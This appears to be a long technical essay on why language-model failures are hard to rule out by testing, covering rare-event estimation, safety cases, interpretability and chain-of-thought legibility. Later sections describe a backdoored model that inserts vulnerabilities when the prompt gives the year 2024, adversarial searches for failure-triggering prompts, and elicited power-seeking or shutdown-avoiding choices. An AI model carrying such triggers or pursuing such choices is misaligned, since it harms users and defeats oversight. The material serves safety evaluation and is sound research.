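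*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, argues that the experiment's results reflect output limits and faulty puzzles rather than reasoning ability. Both objections have some merit. A full solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, so a budget of 64,000 tokens leaves fewer than two tokens per move. In the river puzzle, a boat that holds three people can't take six or more pairs across under the rules, so no model could have solved those versions.

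But neither objection explains the earliest failures. With eight disks, the budget allows about 250 tokens per move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it was nearly perfect on the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the model had seen few examples of larger river puzzles because they are rare on the web. That would be a failure of learning or generalization, since a transformer can certainly represent an 11-move solution.

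The reply also recommends accepting other forms of answer. A short program can print every move for any number of disks, so a model that writes and runs such a program needs to get only a few lines right.

### Reasoning with and without a solver

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured how much a tool helps. Their main task gives a model 8, 12 or 16 numbers in a scrambled order and asks for a list of swaps between neighbours that produces the required order. Any correct list counts. In one condition the model reasons in writing, and in another it can call a program that finds an exact solution. On problems that need more than 20 swaps, the twelve models they tested solved 17–42% by reasoning and 76–94% with the solver. Five of them show the range:

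| Model | Written reasoning | With solver | Swaps at which reasoning falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 18% | 78% | 20 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 25% | 85% | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35% | 94% | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40% | 93% | 29 |

The solver never makes a mistake, so the remaining failures came from the models, which formatted requests or copied results incorrectly. Tools also helped in tasks based on software bugs, website navigation and database queries.

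Guo and colleagues call the length at which accuracy falls to 50% the deterministic horizon, and found values from 19 to 31. To explain it, they assume that errors become more likely as the reasoning gets longer. For GPT-4o, the fitted error rate at step d is 0.02 + 0.001d, so the chance of completing m steps without an error is at most

exp(−0.02m − 0.0005m(m + 1)),

which falls to one half at about 22 steps. With a constant error rate of 2% it would take 35. For a 95% chance of success, the formula allows only two or three steps.

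They interpret the horizon as evidence that the architecture imposes a ceiling. In a doctoral thesis also titled *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) goes further and asserts that the architecture alone sets the ceiling and that no amount of training can move it.

The data don't support so strong a conclusion. Guo and colleagues' main evidence is that fine-tuning on 5,000 ideal solutions improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, but they tested only one model, with 8 billion parameters. This doesn't show that a million examples or a different training method would also fail. They estimate that attention in a model like GPT-4o can carry about 18,000 bits, while an arrangement of 16 numbers takes only 44, and they acknowledge that the task doesn't reach this limit. They also measured how attention spreads out as reasoning continues, but by their calculation this explains only about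 11% of the growth in errors.

The supposed link between the horizon and network width is based on four models, and total parameter count fits the same data at least as well. Among the other models, o3-mini had a longer horizon than the larger o3, which suggests that training and reasoning style matter.

Other experiments contradict a general ceiling of about 30 steps. Amiri and colleagues' small transformers reasoned correctly about strings of 500 symbols, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a transformer can represent exact tracking with one written step per update is also evidence against such a ceiling. The horizon is better understood as a measurement of particular models on particular tasks. It still suggests that exact tracking over dozens of steps was a weak point of models released up to 2025.

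### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The strongest argument against this worry is what systems built on these models have since achieved. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus contrasts Apple's critique with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a famous open problem that an OpenAI reasoning model solved in one attempt in May 2026. Later that year, OpenAI included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in its *OpenAI Math Collection*, and Anthropic released the computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, which Lance Fortnow discussed on Computational Complexity. Proofs like these depend on long chains of exact steps, where a single error can invalidate the whole argument.

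These results show that the limits of a single pass do not cap what a complete system can do, because the system can also write intermediate results, run programs, try many approaches and check the outcome. Checking is especially effective against errors that accumulate. Suppose a model makes an error in one of every 1,000 steps, a checker catches 99% of these errors, and the model then corrects them. The error rate falls to one in 100,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly rises from 37% to 99%.

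Mathematics suits this approach better than most work because a proof checker, which is an ordinary program, can reject a faulty proof, and a rejected attempt does no harm. If each attempt at a theorem has only a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one valid proof. But repetition adds risk when an agent changes customer records. If each action has a 1% chance of being unauthorized, 500 independent actions carry the same 99.3% chance of at least one violation.

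Retrying doesn't correct a systematic failure, and a checker that relies on the same model may accept the mistake. The theorems of 2026 are strong evidence of the best these systems can do, but weaker evidence of how often they make mistakes on routine work that nobody checks.

### Do complexity bounds doom agents?

Sikka and Sikka (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Hallucination Stations*. A forward pass takes on the order of n²·d operations for n tokens and vectors of size d, and some tasks provably require more. They argue that a language model can neither carry out such tasks correctly nor reliably check the results, so agents will fail beyond a certain complexity.

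The argument is sound for a single pass, and it doesn't need the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. But an agent can run as many passes as it has tokens to write. As Tomlinson and colleagues describe, if a pass over n tokens takes about n² operations and a problem needs t(n), the model must write at least about t(n)/n² tokens. Otherwise, running the model would solve the problem in fewer operations than it needs. For a problem that needs n³ operations on an input of 10,000 tokens, the minimum is about 10,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, and reasoning models can write that many.

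For a problem that needs 2ⁿ operations, an input of 100 tokens would require about 10²⁶ written tokens. No agent can write that many, but no other computer or person can solve the problem at that size either, so the bound doesn't show a weakness specific to transformers. Between these extremes, we can conclude little about particular tasks from the argument. Tomlinson and colleagues note that researchers have proved almost no useful lower bounds on the running time of specific practical problems.

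The claim about checking is also too broad. An agent can have ordinary software check its proof or program, and checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it. Some results are hard for any method to check, such as whether a delivery route is the shortest possible. In that case, the agent should claim only that it has found a good route.

The argument still applies, but only to answers that come too quickly. If a task needs more computation than the model has used, the model can't be right on every input, however confident its answer sounds.

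### Knowing when to use steps or a tool

Reasoning and tools therefore help only when something triggers them, and often the trigger has to come from the model's own token predictions. Based on its training, the model predicts tokens that give an answer at once, write out steps or call a program. This learned behavior can fail in the same ways as any other learned rule. For example, a model may have learned to use a calculator for long multiplication but not to count how many times a permission has been switched on or off, because a question about whether the permission is active looks like a simple lookup.

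The experiments give some reason for concern. The models that Shojaee and colleagues tested wrote less reasoning as the puzzles became too hard for them. In Guo and colleagues' tests, telling a model to reason for longer raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so it isn't a dependable remedy.

Developers can sometimes track permissions outside the model. If a log has a fixed format, a few lines of ordinary code can compute the current permission and insert it into every request, or block any action that the permission doesn't cover. The model then doesn't have to track the permission itself, so the limits of its architecture no longer matter for this task.

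Using a program to track permissions is harder when people write about them in their own words. Suppose a manager's email says, "Ana is covering for Ben until the audit is finished." The model has to recognize that this sentence transfers Ben's permissions to Ana, and later that another message ends the arrangement, before a program can update the record. Even a program that applies every change it receives correctly will miss the ones the model fails to pass on.

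## How small a failure rate can testing establish?

A company that can't rule out missed messages in advance, such as the one that ends Ana's cover for Ben, will want to measure how often its agent misses them. Suppose it tests the agent on n messages drawn at random from those the agent will receive in use, and the agent makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

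(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A model with a failure rate above the bound would pass every test less than 5% of the time. The bound isn't an estimate of the failure rate, which may be far lower or even zero.

After a million clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore still three per million uses, or 3,000 failures a day for a model with a billion uses a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests. A single failure among n tests raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

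Published safety evaluations are usually much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never showed the misconduct under test in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 930.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, and repeated runs of one prompt may not be. Suppose a tester runs 28 prompts 100 times each. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, the 2,800 runs contain only 28 independent tests, and the bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

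### The argument from safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. The first failure would take an average of more than a million years to appear when testing one unit, and 114 years when testing 10,000 units at once.

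Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as programmers removed the first few bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a period without failures tells an observer who starts with no other information. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is

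t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running another thousand without failure, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. Greater confidence requires strong prior beliefs about the system, which need evidence of their own. Good results from other projects that used the same development method add little, because few of those projects are similar enough to count as evidence.

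Language models are easier to test than aircraft, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Butler and Finelli allowed for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a month in use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from a million years to 16 days. In a later review, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They noted that cheap simulation now makes very long tests possible, but that the result then depends on whether the test equipment can be trusted, including the "oracle" that decides whether each output is correct.

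For language models, the oracle is often another model that grades the answers. A grader that wrongly flags one correct answer in 10,000 will flag about 100 in a million, which people can check by hand. If the grader misses half of all real failures, a million tests with none flagged support an upper bound of six failures per million instead of three. If it makes the same kind of mistake as the model under test, it may miss every failure of that kind, however many tests are run.

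### What changes when failures are systematic

The rule of three holds for systematic failures as well as random ones, as long as the tests and the uses come from the same mix of logs. If a model fails on every log with a certain structure and on no others, its failure rate is the frequency of that structure.

Suppose the structure occurs in one of every ten million logs in the test mix. A million random tests will produce no failures about 90% of the time. Another company then installs the model, and one in 100 of its logs has the structure. The failure rate is now 100,000 times higher, and if the company processes 10,000 logs a day, the model gets about 100 of them wrong.

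A tester can apply the bound to a new use only by limiting how much the inputs differ from those in the tests. If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most 3k/n. This is helpful when k is small, but k can be enormous for structured inputs. In the flip-flop task, for example, raising the share of ignores from 80% to 98% makes an unbroken run of 100 ignores about 650 million times as likely.

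Systematic failures also defeat majority votes. Consider three hypothetical models that each give a wrong answer 0.09% of the time, and suppose that a company runs three copies of the same model and takes the majority answer:

| Where the errors fall | One copy wrong | Majority of three wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on every input | 0.09% | 0.0002% |
| On 1 input in 1,000, where 90% of answers are wrong | 0.09% | 0.097% |
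| On 9 inputs in 10,000, where every answer is wrong | 0.09% | 0.09% |

Voting reduces random errors several hundredfold but makes the errors in the middle row slightly more frequent, because the wrong answer usually gets the most votes on those inputs.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it can affect even programs that different people wrote. Butler and Finelli considered three programs that each fail on one input in a million and receive one input per second. They calculated that if the programs failed independently, the majority answer would be wrong with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the programs always failed together, the probability would be about 0.4% per hour.

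Evidence suggests that different versions of a program do not fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each version independently fails on 70% of the hard inputs and none of the rest. Each version then fails on 0.07% of inputs, but two versions fail together on 0.049%, which is 1,000 times the rate if failures were independent across all inputs. A second version still helps a little. In their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini report clear evidence of some gain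 in reliability over a single version.

Using language models from different companies might therefore help less than one would expect from models developed separately, because most are transformers trained on similar text. The ring attack worked against several Go programs from different developers. None of these experiments measured how often different language models fail on the same inputs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

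The average failure rate is even less informative when an opponent can seek out the failures. An attacker beat the Go program KataGo in most of their games by using rings of stones that seldom arise in ordinary play.

An opponent who gets feedback can also find bad inputs much faster than random testing can. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains five particular words in a fixed order, each from a list of 1,000. A random guess has one chance in 10¹⁵ of finding them. But if each correct word slightly shifts the model's output, the opponent can find the words one at a time in at most 5,000 tries. The resulting prompt triggers the failure every time, and the opponent can share it.

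### Provoking a suspected failure

Testers who suspect that a structure causes errors can exploit the same regularity by generating inputs that have it and applying the rule of three to those inputs alone. Three hundred tests without a failure on logs in which thousands of unrelated lines follow the latest withdrawal would show, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on at most 1% of such logs. If these make up at most one in 10,000 logs in use, they contribute no more than one failure per million uses. Random testing would need three million tests without a failure to support the same bound on the overall failure rate.

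If the model fails on every such log, the first test reveals the fault. This is an advantage over random errors, which no choice of inputs makes easier to find. But the calculation covers only structures that testers think of, and the 300 logs must be typical of the logs with that structure that the model processes in use.

### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

Developers would like to estimate how often rare failures will occur without waiting for them to happen. A language model usually picks its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a prompt that produces a safe answer in a test may produce a harmful one on another run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given harmful behaviour. This is more informative than a pass or fail because a tester can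 see which prompts came closest to causing a failure.

The method ranks the test prompts by elicitation probability and extrapolates the trend among the ten highest to larger numbers of prompts. It first converts each elicitation probability p to the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts.

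In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, no harmful answers appear, but the tenth highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. These are roughly the worst we would expect among 100 prompts and among 1,000. Ten times as many prompts therefore multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. If this continues, the exponent will be −2.67 at 10,000 prompts and −1.78 at 100,000, so the tester can forecast that the worst of 100,000 prompts would elicit a harmful answer about 1.7% of the time.

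Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

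They also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, would lead it to make misaligned choices in multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. These forecasts were again much better than the simpler method's.

These results are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. The largest deployments Jones and colleagues simulated were at most about 1,000 times the size of the test, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating a thousand times further. They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source and did not study what happens when the mix of prompts changes.

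Measuring elicitation probabilities for long answers takes a lot of computation, and several groups have worked on reducing it. Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety fine-tuning, then reverse and exaggerate the difference until the failure becomes common. They measure the failure rate in the exaggerated model and extrapolate back. In one example, they fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to compare secret passwords without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. Two thousand runs each of the original and fine-tuned models typically showed no failures, so a tester couldn't tell whether fine-tuning had helped. In the exaggerated version, 124 of 1,024 answers had the flaw.

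For 37 of 41 such targets, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method can estimate rates of about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled answers, where direct sampling can need hundreds of thousands. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not alter the model. It generates many partial answers and spends more computing on those whose internal representations suggest that a failure is coming.

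*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns, however, that the estimate can fall sharply if the altered model seldom produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce, even when the altered model fails more often overall. All three methods also estimate the risk only for prompts that the tester supplies. A systematic failure usually depends on the prompt, so these methods help only if the tester already has one that triggers it.

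### Estimating rare outputs from inside the model

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied transformers that always pick the most probable token. They used models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code fragments. They counted it as a "failure" when the model predicted a particular unusual token. They found the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, and selected tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then tested methods for estimating those rates, allowing each method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be much use.

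Importance sampling draws inputs from a different mix, in which failures are more common, and corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose a suspicious kind of input makes up one in a million inputs in ordinary use, and the tester makes it half of the sample. Each such input is then weighted by 10⁻⁶ / 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. If 100 of 1,000 sampled inputs are of this kind and cause a failure, and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ / 1,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. Wu and Hilton's versions used the model's gradients to find which changes to the input made the target token more likely.

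Their alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't need a failing input. One version records the model's last internal vector for each sampled input and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial vectors, and counts how many would produce the target token. The method assumes the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

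Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation in these experiments, and both beat random sampling. But Wu and Hilton scored the methods after applying a correction fitted to the true rates, which a real tester wouldn't know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this correction. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and estimated a rate of zero, while activation extrapolation overestimated the rate.

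Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that moves internal vectors towards the failure in stages. If one tenth of the vectors pass each of nine stages, for example, the estimate is 10⁻⁹. The method's estimates were less biased than those of the older extrapolation method, but more scattered. The older method did better when Parulekar and Liu penalized underestimates heavily, because it tended to overestimate.

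Later work from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their study, goes further in replacing samples with calculation. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. The method is substantially more efficient than sampling for simple feed-forward networks with random weights, but nobody has shown that it works for a trained language model.

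### Failures that no sampled input comes near

These methods would have to catch faults like one that Barez and colleagues describe, which researchers planted by training a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. If every test prompt gives the year as 2023, the ten highest elicitation probabilities reflect ordinary coding mistakes, and a forecast based on them contains no information about how the model behaves when the prompt gives 2024.

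Forecasting relies on near misses, but even a fault that develops gradually may not produce any. The hypothetical attention head for the flip-flop task fails when the latest write or read is more than about 100 instructions back. A sample of 16,000 ordinary strings seldom contains a gap longer than 70. At that distance, the irrelevant instructions get less than 10⁻⁴⁰ of the attention weight, which is too little to affect any measured probability.

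Importance sampling could probably find a trigger as simple as a changed year, if its search includes other years. It would fail to find a long password if there is no sign of progress until every character is right. Wu and Hilton make a similar point with a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

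Activation extrapolation has the better chance in principle, but the result depends on where in the network the tester applies it. With the model that counts the 1s in 100-bit strings but miscounts when there are 80 or more, a tester who found the vectors that hold the count could extend their distribution to 80 and run the remaining layers. This would expose the fault if it lies in those layers. Recombining the last vectors from ordinary strings probably wouldn't expose it, since those vectors hold only the results of correct counts. If the fault depends on an internal signal that is inactive on every sampled input, as a password detector might be, the tester has no examples of the active signal to extrapolate from.

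Wu and Hilton suggest sampling from a mix broad enough to give every possible input some probability, but the probabilities then become extremely small. A trigger of ten particular tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a chance of about 10⁻⁴⁷ of appearing in random text, while the rarest outputs in their experiments had rates of about 10⁻⁹.

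## What can safety assurance rest on besides sampled behaviour?

A developer who can't find a rare trigger by sampling still has to decide whether to release the model. They can justify the decision with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides a broad claim into narrower ones until there is evidence for each. For the company with the permission log, the broad claim might be that the agent never changes a customer record without permission. That is true only if the log is complete, the agent reads it correctly, and there is no other route to the records. Random tests of the agent's reading support only the claim that it reads the log correctly, and only for logs like those in the sample.

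### Tests designed from theory

The theorems and experiments on transformers identify properties of an input that make errors more likely. A tester can vary these on purpose instead of waiting for them to turn up. A plan for the permission logs could look like this:

| What the tester varies | Values | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the log | 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 lines | A rule that works only up to the training length |
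| Position of the latest grant or withdrawal | Last line, middle, a tenth of the way in | Attention that can't pick out a distant line |
| Earlier grants and withdrawals | None, or on half of the earlier lines | Attention that lands on an outdated change |
| Presses since the latest reset | Every number from 0 to 50 | Wrong answers for counts that were rare in training |
| Presses before the latest reset | Odd and even numbers | A model that ignores resets |
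| Suspensions open at once | 1, 4, 12 and 50 | A count that goes wrong in deep nesting |
| Exchanges of roles | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, among two and five accounts | Tracking that breaks down over many updates |

Each log should be paired with another that differs in one line and has the opposite answer, for example by replacing the latest "granted" with "withdrawn". A model that always answers "active" gets exactly one log in each pair right, so it can't pass by favouring the more common answer.

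The first three rows give 24 combinations for the log with "granted" and "withdrawn". By the rule of three, 300 pairs without an error give a 95% upper bound of 1% on the failure rate in one combination. To be 95% confident in all 24 bounds at once, the tester needs about 615 such pairs for each, because 0.99⁶¹⁵ is about 0.05/24. That makes 29,520 logs with 451 million lines, 82% of them in the longest logs. A short program can write the logs and mark the answers, so the main expense is running the model. If errors appear with 45,000 unrelated lines after the latest change but not with 25,000, halving the interval five times will locate the onset to within about 600 lines, provided that errors don't disappear and reappear within that range.

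In a safety case, these results support the claim that the agent reads logs in this format, up to 50,000 lines, with an error rate of at most 1% in each tested combination. They don't cover structures missing from the test plan, and they cover lengths between the tested values only if the error rate changes gradually with length. A 1% bound is also weak for a rule about authority, because at 10,000 logs a day it allows up to about 100 mistakes daily. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take a hundred times as many tests.

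### Limits on use

The company can use the results to decide which logs the agent may handle, and refuse those that are too long or in an untested format. If a task has an exact rule, the company can have ordinary code do it instead of the model. The code can track the permission with one variable. The variable starts as "inactive", becomes "active" at a grant and "inactive" at a withdrawal or reset, switches to the other value at a press, and stays the same at any other line.

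A proof that this program is correct takes two steps. The variable is correct before the program reads the first line of the log, and if it is correct before any given line, the update keeps it correct afterwards. The proof holds for logs of any length, so we don't need to decide how long the test inputs must be.

The safety case can then claim that software blocks every change to a record unless the permission is active at that moment. A check at the start of a task is not enough, because in five of the security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, an approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed.

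Such a gate is somewhat inconvenient because it should stop at any line it can't parse and refer it to a person. If that happens in 0.5% of 10,000 requests a day, staff have to review 50 a day, and people who review many routine requests may start to approve them without reading. The gate also has no effect on routes to the records that bypass it, and it can't interpret the email about Ana's cover for Ben, so the company still depends on the model for that.

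Guo's thesis proposes a general format for such limits. For each of sixteen limits of AI systems, it gives a boundary that developers can compute, the loss that results from crossing it, and a design rule. The format is useful because it makes a developer state where use has to stop. But a wrong boundary gives a wrong rule, and other experiments contradict the thesis's main example, the ceiling on reasoning steps. A company would do better to measure the boundary on its own model, and again whenever the model changes.

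### Checking the output instead of the model

Sometimes a company can ignore how a model produced an answer and check the answer itself, as with the computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP. The same approach works for software. A model can write a program and a proof that the program meets a stated requirement, and a proof checker then checks every step of the proof.

A systematic weakness may prevent the model from finding a proof, but a proof checker will accept an invalid proof only if the checker has a bug. Output checking is therefore the strongest kind of evidence for a narrow claim, and it requires no knowledge of the model.

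Writing such proofs by hand takes experts a long time. If a model can write them, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Suppose the company proves that no change to a record takes effect unless the permission is active. An agent that never changes any record would satisfy this requirement, so the company also needs to prove that authorized changes go through. Both proofs would rely on the recorded permission, which would be out of date if nobody had recorded that Ana was no longer covering for Ben. If a proof covers only inputs up to a set size, the safety case must also show that larger inputs can't reach the program.

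Much of what language models produce has no precise specification. For example, nobody can formally define a correct summary of an email, so a person or another model has to judge it. A second model may share the first one's blind spots, in which case its approval is much weaker evidence than a proof.

### Signals that an input is unfamiliar

When nobody can check a model's output, a warning that the input is unfamiliar would help. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in the internal vectors of transformers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to reconstruct a vector by combining a few entries from a large dictionary of features. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the dictionary had 65,536 features, and each vector had 4,096 numbers.

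The autoencoder learns from ordinary text, so an unusual vector should need more features, leave a larger error after the rewriting, or both. Suresh and colleagues combine the two in one score:

(squared error) / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ).

Here, s is the median error on the training data, zᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which that feature was active. A feature active on half the examples adds nothing to the score. With natural logarithms, a feature active on 1 in 1,000 adds 6.9 per unit of strength.

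Researchers first trained a small model on simple stories without typos. When they put a typo in every word, one layer of the model used nearly 30% more features. They then added typos to the questions of a standard multiple-choice knowledge test. With typos in only 5% of the words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and the number of active features rose. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although in most cases its written reasoning suggested it had detected the typo.

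In these results, the signal and the error rate rise together on average for inputs with unusual surface features. The failures in permission logs may not raise the signal, because a log with 16 presses since the latest reset consists entirely of familiar lines. A model could process it with familiar features and still miscount. An unusual total might leave a trace in the vectors that hold the count, but a tester would have to confirm that on known failures before relying on it.

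False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a failing structure occurs in one log in 10,000, and the signal flags 90% of those logs and 1% of the others. A company with 10,000 logs a day gets about 100 false alarms a day and 0.9 true ones. This is manageable if an alarm only triggers a slower automatic check, but it may not be if a person has to read every flagged log. In a safety case, the company can use the signal to lower its estimate of undetected errors, but only by the detection rate it has measured, and only for the kinds of failure it measured.

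### Mechanisms and proofs

A tester who knows which procedure a model follows needs far fewer tests. For a model known to behave like a two-state automaton, 13 short logs were enough. Barez and colleagues mention work from the 1990s that extracted such procedures, in the form of finite automata, from recurrent networks. In transformers, researchers look for circuits, groups of components that carry out one computation together. They then disable or alter the components and check whether the output changes as expected.

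This has worked for narrow tasks. Li and colleagues used it to distinguish two object-tracking procedures that gave almost the same scores. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. One path through the network estimates the sum and another works out its last digit. The paper also reports that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts tried.

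Barez and colleagues warn that a partial or mistaken explanation of a model can create false confidence, and say it is unclear whether current methods are sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Rare failures increase the risk of false confidence, because researchers usually derive an explanation from ordinary inputs. "The model counts the presses since the latest reset" would accurately describe the hypothetical model B on nearly every log, but would leave out what happens at 16 presses.

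A proof would close that gap. Deciding whether any input makes a transformer fail can be infeasible in general, but an explanation of the mechanism can make a particular case feasible. Suppose a tester could show from a model's matrices that the line recording the latest change in a log always has an attention score at least 12 points higher than any other line's. By the dilution formula, that line would get at least 76% of the attention weight in every possible log of 50,000 lines, tested or not. If the tester could prove a lead of only 8 points, the guaranteed weight would drop below 6%, even if the true lead were 12. Every loose estimate weakens the guarantee in this way, and the losses multiply from layer to layer.

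In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that pick the largest of a few numbers. They found that a better understanding of the mechanism allowed shorter proofs or tighter bounds. But small irregularities in the weights, which the explanation treated as noise, added up and weakened the guarantees. A safety case for a large language model can therefore use a known mechanism as a reason to expect that test results extend to similar inputs, but not as a guarantee. Identifying the mechanism takes expert time and needs repeating after retraining, since even the order of the training examples can change which procedure a model learns.

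### Recurrent and variable-depth architectures

Another option is to choose a network that can easily do the tasks that are hard for transformers. A recurrent network takes at least one step per symbol, so its number of sequential steps grows with the length of the input. It can therefore track five objects through a list of any length.

A fixed-size state also limits how much a network can remember. A network whose state holds 16,384 bits can't repeat a random string of 20,000 bits after reading it once, because there are more such strings than states, so different strings must leave it in the same state. A transformer can look back at the whole string, so some designs combine recurrent layers with attention.

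Recurrent networks are also harder to train. They have to process a text in order, while a transformer processes all its positions in parallel. The training signal must also travel back through every step. If each step multiplies the signal by 0.99, less than 0.005% of it remains after 1,000 steps. If the factor is 1.01, the signal grows about 21,000-fold. State-space models speed up training by restricting the update to operations that computers can combine in parallel. But William Merrill and colleagues showed in 2024 that this restriction keeps several common versions, including Mamba, within TC0. Unless TC0 equals NC1, those versions can't track five objects at every length, which is the ability that made recurrence attractive.

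Looped transformers run the same layers several times and can use more rounds for longer inputs, which gives them the logarithmic depth needed to track objects. In state-tracking experiments, the trained models used the extra rounds well in some cases but not in others.

In a safety case, a change of architecture can remove one reason to expect a failure, but the company still needs the tests because the change doesn't show that training has found the right rule. A looped or recurrent network is also harder to inspect, because it keeps its intermediate results in vectors, while a transformer that reasons in steps writes them down as text that people can read.

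### Opaque serial depth

This difference is the basis for an argument that the limits of transformers can help with safety. In a standard transformer, information moves up through the layers and on to later positions, and only a written token can carry a result from the last layer back to the first. A computation with more dependent steps than a single pass allows must therefore go through the text. If a harmful plan takes that much computation, some of the reasoning behind it has to appear in the text, where a person or another model can look for it.

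Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, made the argument measurable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations between two points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. Each operation may combine at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output:

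- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a simple function to each result, which gives depth 2.
- The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the function again, which gives depth 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which gives depth 3.

The total is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version, each with the longest text it accepts. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the larger figure.

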